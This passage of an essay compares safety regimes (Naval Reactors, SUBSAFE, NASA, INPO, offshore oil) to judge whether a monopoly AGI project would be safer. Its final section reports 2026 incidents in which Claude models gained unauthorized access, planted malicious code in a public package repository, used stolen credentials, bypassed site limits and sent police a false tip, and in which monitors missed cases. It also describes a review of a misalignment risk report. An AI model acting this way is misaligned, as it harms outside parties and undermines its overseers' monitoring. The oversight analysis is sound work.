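K-27 had reactors cooled by liquid metal. In May 1968 impurities in the metal blocked the flow through part of one core, and the fuel overheated. Radioactive material spread through the submarine, which returned to port on its other reactor. The *Database of radiological incidents and related events* from Johnston's Archive lists nine deaths and 83 injuries. Repairs failed, and the navy scuttled the boat in 1981. Rickover had given up on liquid metal after Seawolf's leaks, but the Soviet navy later built a class of submarines that used it.

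The third accident involved a pressurized-water reactor, the type NR uses. Johnston, in *K-431 submarine reactor accident, 1985*, describes a submarine with two such reactors of 70 megawatts each, refueling in Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok. Workers were lifting one reactor's lid to fix a bad seal when it rose too far and pulled up the control rods, which absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction. The reactor surged in power and exploded, killing ten people. According to *Chazhma Bay, Russia*, a page by an anti-nuclear campaign, the accident exposed more than 290 people to radiation.

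By one count, Soviet submarines had ten reactor accidents, only four of them at sea. The other six happened during construction, refueling, repair, modification or shutdown. Luck is unlikely to explain why NR has had none. Even if the Soviet fleet had accumulated twice as many reactor-years as NR, the Soviet accident rate would imply five accidents for NR, and the chance of having none would be below 1%.

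The US and Soviet navies were both tempted to save weight at the crew's expense. Duncan's history records that a chief of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinner radiation shielding in 1957 and Rickover refused. Rickover told a House subcommittee in 1979 that removing 100 tons of shielding would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but expose its crew to ten times as much radiation (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*). The designers of the first Soviet nuclear submarines, the November class, chose differently. According to The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer*, they got more power from the reactors by giving up safety and reliability, and poor shielding often made the crews ill.

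Schedule pressure was probably one reason for the difference. The first Soviet nuclear submarine went to sea more than three years after Nautilus, and K-19 was part of a hurried effort to match American missile submarines. The Soviet program had no rival at home but was still racing one abroad. NR was racing too, but it was ahead, and a leader can more easily stop to rebuild something. A monopoly AGI project in one country would be under similar pressure if another country were close behind.

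The Soviet government was also more secretive than NR. NR classifies a great deal, but the Soviets treated even the existence of the Chazhma Bay base as a secret and hid the accident there for years. Foreigners had to piece the record together. *Meltdown at Sea*, a press article in the CIA's public reading room, counts at least 12 major Soviet nuclear accidents at sea but notes that details are scanty.

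US submarines, by contrast, visited foreign ports where other people could measure radioactivity. In May 1968 a Japanese monitoring boat at Sasebo briefly detected unusual radioactivity near USS Swordfish. Duncan recounts that the reading was a thousandth of the accepted limits. Nine days later NR had three senior people in Tokyo, and they found no sign that the submarine had released anything. Japan still suspended visits by nuclear ships until October. The US Navy could therefore lose access to a port over even a suspected leak, which gave NR a reason for care that the operators of a fleet in closed bays didn't have.

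An advocate of single ownership can fairly object that the Soviet navy was not a single owner in NR's sense. The state owned everything, but separate ministries built the ships and developed the reactors, and the navy operated both. No official had Rickover's authority over the whole life of a reactor. But this objection narrows the claim considerably, because it implies that putting a technology under one government is not enough. A national AGI project divided among several agencies could be closer to the Soviet arrangement than to NR.

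### The Army's reactor in Idaho

The US Army's reactor program had more in common with NR than the Soviet navy did. Like NR, it was a joint program with the AEC, and military crews ran its plants. It began only a few years after NR. The Army wanted small reactors to power remote bases. Idaho National Laboratory describes the Army's Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One (SL-1), which started up in August 1958, as the first of several prototypes.

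On January 3, 1961, three men on the night shift were preparing SL-1 to restart after the Christmas break. They had to reconnect the control rods to the motors that moved them. Investigators concluded that one of them pulled the central rod much too far out by hand. The rod had a history of sticking, so he may have been tugging at it when it came free. Within a few thousandths of a second, the power surged far beyond the reactor's design limit of three megawatts, and water around the fuel flashed into steam. The explosion killed all three men.

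Moving a single control rod should not have been enough to start SL-1, and an AEC commissioner, Robert Wilson, promised Congress that future designs would rule this out. The accident also had organizational causes. A history of the Idaho site by Idaho National Laboratory (2024) explains that the Argonne laboratory finished the plant and handed it to the Army's operating contractor, Combustion Engineering. So one organization had designed the reactor, another supervised its operation, soldiers and sailors worked the shifts, and the AEC oversaw all of it. Any of them could have treated the sticking rods as a reason to shut the reactor down until someone fixed them.

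According to Idaho National Laboratory's account of the inquiry, the investigating board did not hold the military crew responsible and instead examined the layers of administration above it. Wilson blamed the contractor for letting unqualified people make operating decisions.

SL-1 is good evidence for Rickover's view that shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible. Duncan draws the same lesson, though he was writing an authorized history of NR. At NR, a sticking control rod would have called for an event report to the director, who had the authority to keep the reactor shut down. But Wilson wanted independent groups to regularly inspect every reactor the AEC owned or licensed. He did not propose appointing one powerful owner. SL-1 also differed from NR's reactors in design, so a better design might have saved the three men even under the same confused management.

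The accidents at SL-1 and on K-431 happened in much the same way, 24 years apart. In both, the reactor was supposed to be shut down, and workers accidentally raised one or more of the control rods that were holding back the chain reaction. Maintenance can therefore be as dangerous as operation, and the training of maintenance workers was one of the sharpest differences between NR and the civilian industry.

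### Three Mile Island and Rickover's testimony

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the loop had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Nobody died, because the building contained nearly all the radioactive material. In Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Subcommittee on Clean Air and Nuclear Safety*, a speaker said the cleanup took nearly 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

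The best argument for single ownership comes from an incident 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators made the same mistake the Three Mile Island crew would later make. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island, which belonged to a different utility. Rickover told the subcommittee that NR applied what it learned at one plant to all its plants.

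He gave this testimony eight weeks after the accident, when he was responsible for 153 reactors. He described how NR worked and how its plants differed from civilian ones, but he would not judge the accident because the facts were incomplete and lawsuits were likely.

Some of the differences came from the purpose of the ships, which needed large safety margins for military reasons, whoever was in charge of their reactors. Naval reactors had to withstand battle shocks far greater than the earthquakes that civilian designers planned for, and they had to change power much faster. A utility whose reactor shuts down can draw electricity from other plants, but a submarine depends on its own. NR therefore designed for the worst believable conditions rather than average ones, kept systems simple enough to need little automatic control, and tested each design in a prototype on land.

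Rickover considered training at least as important as design, and 88 of the 111 pages he submitted were about training. NRC staff compared the naval and civilian systems soon afterward and found that the utilities recruited operators from conventional power stations, government reactors and the general public. In *Power Plant Staffing*, a more detailed comparison commissioned by the NRC, Wegner (1980) noted that everyone who maintained a naval reactor had completed the same year of nuclear training as its operators. Most also operated the equipment they repaired. The NRC had no eligibility rules for most civilian maintenance trades. The minimum training at a utility was two or three days of general orientation and two or three more on radiation.

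Supervision was also closer on a ship, where the officer in charge of the reactor could have a more experienced officer beside him within seconds. At a civilian plant, the senior operator on shift was sometimes the only person on site with a senior license and had to telephone for help. Wegner pointed out that the civilian system therefore relied more on a single operator, even though it required less of its staff.

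Wegner had been Rickover's deputy, and his comparison has a weakness, which he acknowledged in part. He visited no civilian plants and relied on documents from three utilities and his own knowledge. For the Navy's side, he used Rickover's testimony. He was thus partly comparing what the Navy required with what the utilities did, and later cases such as the falsified water tests on Hampton show that Navy crews didn't always do what NR required. Still, the difference between a year of training and a few days is too large to be explained by this weakness alone.

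The gap might still have come from military discipline or money rather than from single ownership. Rickover rejected the first explanation in a letter to President Carter that December, arguing that civilian plants could achieve enough discipline if they hired capable people and held them accountable. He had some evidence from the Shippingport power station. Duquesne Light, a private utility, operated the plant under NR's supervision, and NR kept a representative there who could shut it down. When executives from other utilities met Rickover in August 1979, one disliked the idea of giving an outsider that power. Rickover replied that his representative had used it only twice since 1957, and a Duquesne executive said it had not been a burden.

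One plant's record is too short to prove much about accidents, but it does show that a company could run a reactor while someone outside the company had the power to shut it down. The utilities could also have shared the Davis-Besse warning without merging, and after 1979 they set up an organization to share such warnings.

### The same Navy outside the engine room

The comparisons so far involve different countries, machines or employers. A comparison with the US Navy's own accidents has fewer of these differences, especially on submarines, where the officers who navigate the boat have usually gone through NR's selection and training.

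On January 8, 2005, USS San Francisco was traveling from Guam to Australia at top speed, more than 500 feet down, when it hit an undersea mountain. The chart in use did not show the mountain, but other charts on board marked a possible hazard nearby. The impact tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the inner hull held and the reactor kept working. The crew got enough air into the tanks to surface, and the boat returned to Guam under its own power.

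SUBSAFE plausibly helped San Francisco survive, although the officials who credited it helped run the program, and nobody knows how an uncertified boat would have fared. Thresher sank after it lost propulsion and could not blow its tanks, while San Francisco still had propulsion and could blow its tanks. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors had protected the hull, the ballast system and the reactor, but neither program covered the choice of a safe route. The Navy's investigators blamed the crew's voyage planning, and the Navy removed the captain.

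Sixteen years later another crew made similar mistakes. On October 2, 2021, USS Connecticut hit an uncharted undersea mountain in the South China Sea, injuring 11 sailors. Navy investigators concluded that the accident was preventable and criticized the crew's navigation planning, teamwork and handling of risk. The Navy removed the captain, the second-in-command and the senior enlisted sailor from their posts.

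Two destroyers had much worse accidents in 2017. USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan on June 17, killing seven sailors, and USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on August 21, killing ten. The McCain's crew had become confused about which station was controlling the steering. Congress's auditors reported that by June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. The ships kept sailing because commanders needed them for missions and could approve risk-management plans in place of up-to-date certification.

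The Navy would not start a reactor with an unqualified crew, yet it was sending out destroyers whose crews had not renewed their qualifications. Differences in the people can explain only part of this. Few destroyer officers had NR's training, but the captains of the submarines San Francisco and Connecticut did, and they still planned poorly in the control room despite their discipline in the engine room.

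A better explanation is that NR's discipline depends on rules, inspectors and a power to refuse that apply only to the reactor plant. Navigation had no comparable office to set standards, train people to meet them, examine every crew and keep a ship in port if necessary. On the destroyers, the officers who wanted the ships at sea belonged to the same chain of command as those who could excuse a lapse, an arrangement SUBSAFE was designed to prevent.

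NR kept its year of training, but in 2003 the Navy saved money by replacing much of the classroom course for new surface-ship officers with a set of computer discs to study aboard ship.

Copying a single part of NR's system would not have fixed this. Rickover told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble. The admiral asked for the procedure NR used to identify faulty equipment, but it didn't solve his problem. Rickover thought the admiral had been looking for a checklist that would work by magic. NR's procedure presumably depended on people who understood the equipment and on a headquarters that insisted on repairs.

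Navigation is also harder to standardize than reactor operation, because NR designs the reactors it regulates, while no navy controls the seabed or a passing tanker. NR's methods might have prevented fewer accidents on the bridge than they have in the engine room, though they could still have stopped a ship from sailing with an unqualified crew.

### Whether single ownership was necessary or sufficient

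Single ownership is clearly not sufficient for safety if it only means that one organization owns everything. The Soviet state owned all its submarines, and the US Navy owns all its destroyers. An advocate can narrow the claim to one expert office with authority over the technology's whole life, but then NR is almost the only case left. Britain's navy is not an independent second case, since its first nuclear submarine used an American reactor. These comparisons can't test a theory that excludes every failed owner and rests on one success.

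Single ownership does not look necessary either. No US power reactor has melted its fuel since Three Mile Island, though many companies still own them. SUBSAFE has kept its safety record with authority split among several offices. The comparisons do suggest that someone with technical knowledge must be able to stop the work, and that lessons must reach everyone who runs the same kind of machine. A single owner can arrange both easily, but so can an industry with a strong regulator or a shared technical body.

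NR also had several other advantages that could explain part of its record.

- *Small reactors.* Three Mile Island's damaged reactor was about 40 times as powerful as one of K-431's. A smaller core produces less heat after shutdown, so it is easier to keep cool. But the Soviet reactors were small, and SL-1 was tiny, so size alone did not prevent accidents.
- *Assured budgets.* Congress paid for NR's long training and for rebuilding equipment that Rickover disliked. Utilities had to justify their costs to the officials who set electricity prices, and Wegner found that they kept their maintenance staff to a minimum.
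- *A stable mission.* NR has improved one type of reactor for one customer since the 1950s. NASA (2003) listed this stability, along with NR's long relationships with its main contractors, among its key attributes. The Army was still trying out prototypes when SL-1 exploded.
- *A powerful patron.* In 1953 the Navy passed Rickover over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until a special board reconsidered. Rickover testified that Congress had supported him fully for 30 years, and that the Navy had been less consistent.

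Support from Congress may have mattered most, because it kept Rickover's refusals from being overruled. A Soviet engineer who wanted thicker shielding had no independent legislature to appeal to. Congress was also demanding and could have withdrawn its support after an accident, so NR had to satisfy it to stay free of Navy pressure. A monopoly AGI project could probably get a large budget and political protection, but it could not count on a small, well-understood machine or decades of stable work. If the politicians protecting it never asked hard questions, it would also lack one of the pressures that kept NR careful.

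## What happened when others copied the practices

Several organizations have copied practices from NR and SUBSAFE, usually after their own accidents. Each attempt is a rough experiment because the organization adopted some practices but not others. NASA had already tried once, after Challenger, to make its safety staff independent, and that attempt shows what can happen when an organization copies only the outline of a reform.

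### NASA's first safety office

In June 1986 the commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended that NASA create a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office the next month but did not give it that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Each space flight center kept its own safety staff, funded mostly by the programs they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

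By 2003 the manager of the shuttle program had only one person on his safety staff. An official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The program tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

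In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. The safety staff in the key meetings said little. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

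### What the Columbia board took from the Navy

The investigating board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, compared NASA with NR, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, three organizations that it thought managed high risks well. Aerospace is a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch and has no responsibility for their cost or schedule. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches Aerospace checked and 14.6% for commercial ones, though differences between the rockets may explain some of the gap.

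The board concluded that all three organizations kept control of technical requirements away from managers who had to worry about cost and schedule. That describes SUBSAFE well but only partly describes NR. A submarine's program manager can't overrule NR about the reactor, but NR's director also has to deliver the reactors. The board's recommendation for NASA was therefore closer to SUBSAFE than to NR.

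The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent authority to set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The board also wanted headquarters to control and pay for the shuttle's safety staff, roughly what the Challenger commission had asked for 17 years earlier.

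The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that people inside NASA would resist these changes. At a hearing in September 2003, the chairman of the House Committee on Science complained that NASA was already advertising safety changes that didn't seem to address the board's findings (printed in the committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2004).

### How NASA built the authority and then rebuilt it

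NASA hired Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral who had briefed the board on SUBSAFE, to help set up the new authority. SpaceNews reported that NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, called the authority one of the board's most difficult organizational recommendations.

The first version borrowed NAVSEA's method of giving formal warrants to named experts. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. They could approve or refuse exceptions to technical standards in their fields. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool, and no warrant holder could report to a program manager. If the two disagreed about human safety, either could take the dispute to headquarters. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists the authority, meant to instill an engineering "conscience," among the changes NASA said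 it had made.

This version lasted about a year before a new administrator, Michael Griffin, changed it. According to notes SpaceRef published from an early meeting with NASA's centers, Griffin promised to improve the authority but not to "salute and say yes sir" to outside panels. The warrant holders had formed a network spread across the agency rather than an ordinary department. Griffin moved their powers into the centers' existing engineering organizations, under the center directors. He also objected that some engineers had come to believe they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve.

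But Griffin kept the central idea. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are adequate for safety, the program manager certifies that the program has met them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied. This is very close to SUBSAFE's three-way check. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the people with this authority are funded independently of the projects they oversee, and unresolved disputes can go as far as the administrator. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* lists separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

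The revision probably made the authority easier to sustain, because it gave the experts a permanent organization and colleagues to do the analysis. It also put them closer to the work they had to judge. They reported to a center director, and a director who wants the center's projects to succeed is less detached than an official in Washington.

### What the record since then shows

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew came home. But NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67%. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit. The safe flights are therefore weak evidence that the technical authority helped.

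Congress did add a lasting outside check. It had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. According to NASA, after Columbia Congress required the panel to report every year on NASA's safety culture and NASA's compliance with the board's recommendations. The panel's *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) describes leadership, risk management and safety culture as its main focus for the previous two years.

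A harder test came in June 2024, when two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. The capsule had trouble maneuvering as it approached the station. NASA brought it back empty, and the astronauts didn't return until March 2025. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, NASA started an independent investigation in February 2025, and the investigators finished that November.

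Investigators found that hardware failures on Boeing's Starliner had combined with "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" to put the crew at unacceptable risk (Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*). In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the flight in the agency's most serious class of mishap, alongside Challenger and Columbia. He said it should have been classified that way from the start and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026)).

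Deciding how seriously to treat an abnormal event was close to one of the powers the Columbia board had wanted to take away from program managers. NASA had had formal technical authorities for almost 20 years by then, and the pressure still affected that decision. But nobody died, and NASA chose the cautious way to bring the crew home, so some things do seem to have changed since Columbia.

### The weapons sites in NR's own agency

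The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites should have been an easier place to copy NR, because they deal with nuclear hazards and since 2000 have belonged to the same agency as NR, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). After the Columbia accident, the NNSA's head asked a team to look for similar weaknesses in the agency. *NNSA Lessons Learned and Recommendations* (2004) found organizational problems like NASA's, above all that the same people controlled both the schedule and the technical requirements. The team recommended a chief engineer's office. It left NR out of the review because NR's safety program was already strong, and mentioned only that NR's methods might deserve a later look.

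So NR's practices had not spread even to other offices of its own agency, and the department was moving away from them. It planned to give contractors larger rewards for meeting schedules and budgets, tell them what to achieve but not how, and rely more on their own safety assessments. The NNSA had already stopped routine site inspections by headquarters. Officials defended the plans by pointing to falling injury rates, but Matthews replied that NASA's injury rates had also been excellent before it lost each shuttle.

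His report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board used NR and SUBSAFE as benchmarks and rated the department on 68 attributes of a safe organization. The department substantially met 5, partly met 32 and needed to improve on 31. Its worst results were in technical expertise, safety resources and checking its own performance. The ratings were the judgments of the Safety Board, which had an interest in more oversight, but the NNSA's own team had reached similar conclusions.

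In May 2004 the Safety Board recommended a central authority with technical expertise to control nuclear safety requirements and exceptions to them. The department accepted the recommendation in July, then gave this responsibility to officials at about the under-secretary level, supported by chiefs of nuclear safety with small expert staffs. The NNSA still had such a chief more than a decade later, so the change lasted at least formally.

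Its effect on the sites is less impressive. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an absorbent that reacted with the waste. The repository closed for nearly three years, and the inspector general was still criticizing Los Alamos in 2015.

This may be partly because the department had not adopted NR's long terms for its leader or its fixed fees for laboratories. Matthews found that most senior officials at the department's headquarters stayed for only about two years. Even a central authority that can refuse exceptions can't easily make up for leaders who leave before they understand the work or for contracts that reward speed.

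### How the utilities copied the nuclear navy

The utilities had no common owner to impose NR's practices on them. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, and many former nuclear submariners joined him.

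INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including people who do the same jobs at other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews, reading records and interviewing staff, then grades the plant. The results are confidential, but the heads of the utilities hear them at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to them.

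INPO also collects event reports from every plant, picks out those relevant to other plants and warns their owners. Its teams later check whether plants have acted on the warnings. This system addressed the failure to pass on the Davis-Besse warning before Three Mile Island. INPO also accredits training programs, including those for maintenance workers.

The National Academies' 2016 study *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* treats INPO as a model. It also credits INPO with lowering insurance costs for companies that comply and putting pressure on those that fall behind. The utilities' mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The study draws on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' main reason for cooperating, which was that an accident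 at one company's plant could ruin all the others.

INPO cannot shut a reactor, and it has sometimes needed help from the NRC, which can. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning letter to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

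The industry's performance improved greatly, but not right away. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same 20 years, the combined radiation dose to workers at an average reactor fell from about 790 rem to about 120.

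The absence of US meltdowns since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence. Only about a tenth of US reactor-years to date came before that accident. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of coming that early. If the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 in 1966 is also counted, the chance that both would come that early is about 1%.

These gains were not all due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979 and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners a strong financial reason to keep reactors running. Mergers also put more reactors under fewer companies, so an advocate of consolidation could fairly attribute part of the improvement to it. But many separate owners remained, and much of the improvement came before the largest mergers.

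The system has also missed at least one very serious fault. In early 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water. Matthews reports that the plant had been considered the best performer in its region. The operator's own reviews and the NRC had both overlooked signs of the leak, including air coolers clogged with rust, and INPO hadn't caught it during its visits either. The plant had plenty of information about acid corrosion from lessons shared among owners, but someone still had to connect that information with the rust.

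### Why offshore oil is harder

In 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. In a 2016 study, the National Academies used SUBSAFE as an example of how a safety culture can change and last. They meant it to illustrate general principles and did not expect oil companies to copy its details.

They particularly admired SUBSAFE's audits. About 80% of an audit team comes from other facilities that undergo the same audits, and the rest from the facility under review. The auditors try not to surprise or punish people, so that everyone can learn from the faults they find. This approach is much closer to INPO's visits than to the unannounced inspections by NR's field offices.

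The study describes five obstacles offshore:

- Companies find safety culture hard to define and measure, and many treat it as the same thing as having a formal safety management system.
- Some executives are much more committed to safety than others.
- The industry is split among large producers, small operators and layers of contractors.
- It still has habits of risk-taking and of blaming individuals, which discourage people from reporting mistakes.
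- Government inspectors know how to check equipment but have little training in judging a company's culture.

Fragmentation may be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. After Macondo, the offshore oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety to share good practice, but some large operators and many small ones had not joined by 2016. Small firms may also doubt that they can afford the immediate costs. The nuclear utilities had been fragmented too, but they all ran the same few kinds of reactor and had reason to fear that one more accident would put them out of business.

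The National Academies wanted the industry to lead the change, with regulators mostly encouraging it, because they feared that new rules would produce resistance and box-ticking. They did want stiff penalties for companies that performed badly. Yet they stress in describing SUBSAFE that a submarine can't operate without certification, while industrial plants often run with known faults. A voluntary program that borrows the training and friendly audits but has no comparable power to refuse permission to operate would lack the part of SUBSAFE that keeps a safety rule in force when following it becomes expensive.

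The study's other example suggests that such change can be slow. An international oil company began sponsoring safety research in 1986, but its progress stalled in the 1990s. In 2009 it introduced 12 rules that employees had to follow or lose their jobs. The company's worldwide deaths fell from 26 in 2008 to 5 in 2014, almost 30 years after it began sponsoring the research.

### Which practices survived the move

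| Attempt | Mainly copied | Mainly left out | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after Challenger | A headquarters safety office | Direct authority and separate funding | Set up in weeks; ineffective when Columbia was lost 17 years later |
| NASA after Columbia | Expert control of requirements and waivers | NR's long terms and stable technology | Rebuilt after about a year, then lasted; schedule pressure returned with Starliner |
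| Energy Department | A central authority for nuclear safety rules | Long terms and fixed-fee contracts | Lasted at headquarters; serious faults at sites a decade later |
| Civilian nuclear power | Training standards, inspections and shared event reports | A single owner and control of design | Founded in nine months; most gains took 10 to 20 years |
| Offshore oil | Shared lessons and safety management systems | A certificate that an independent body can refuse | Still incomplete in 2016, six years after Macondo |

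Training, event reports and visits by outside experts were the easiest practices to copy, perhaps because they also help a manager run a plant well. A reactor that shuts down less often is usually safer and more profitable. The power to refuse was harder to copy because it exists to stop managers from doing something they want to do. NASA left it out in 1986 and needed two attempts to establish it after Columbia, and INPO had to rely on the NRC for it.

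These five cases are a small and biased sample. Most of the reforms followed a disaster, when an organization is likely to improve for a while no matter what it copies. Civilian reactors also resemble naval ones far more than a shuttle or an oil rig does. Still, the results don't favor single ownership. NASA and the Energy Department each had one head who could have imposed the Navy's practices, and both struggled to make them work. The best-documented improvement came from dozens of separate companies that feared each other's mistakes and whose regulator could shut them down.

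## How AI developers now report and inspect their own failures

The leading AI developers already have versions of incident reports and visits by outside experts, two practices that spread easily from the nuclear navy to other industries. They have nothing like SUBSAFE's certificate, which an independent office can refuse to issue. A monopoly AGI project would probably recruit from these companies, so it would start with their habits.

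### Searching for incidents after the fact

An AI model that works on its own leaves a transcript, which records the commands it ran, the pages it opened and much of its written reasoning. Developers collect far more transcripts than people can read, so they may discover an incident only when they search the transcripts months later.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents. All three happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model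 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Six weeks later, Anthropic corrected this account. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

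The company also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It had based that explanation on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, but by September it thought this reasoning was biased. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

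*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the July explanation had reached Congress in a letter that Anthropic later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

The first accounts of the Navy's cheating and falsification cases also understated them, so the problem is not unique to AI companies. Anthropic at least published its own correction quickly. It then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

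That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The reviewer was also a model from the same family as the models under review. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. These checks could therefore fail together, as the checks on USS Hampton did.

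### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

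In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

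Claude sent the tip on July 18. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it in October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." The harm was small because the police website's spam filter caught the tip after Anthropic's own controls had let it through.

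Anthropic's response was stronger than its monitoring. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations and intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training. Naval Reactors would probably consider this a good response to an event report because it removed the hazard instead of just adding an instruction about forms.

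However, NR also sends its reports to other sites with the same equipment. Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, but it did not publicly name the organizations, partly at their request, and it gave less detail to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects the victims but makes it harder for other developers and website owners to learn from each case.

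### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It serves a similar purpose to a SUBSAFE certification file, but it is an argument rather than a set of test records. The section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in the August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's list of possible dangers is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

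In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their reason was mainly that the models weren't capable enough, not that the training or safeguards were good. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the report's public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

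Agreement on these grounds won't last as models improve, just as judging a reactor safe because it is small gives no assurance about a larger one.

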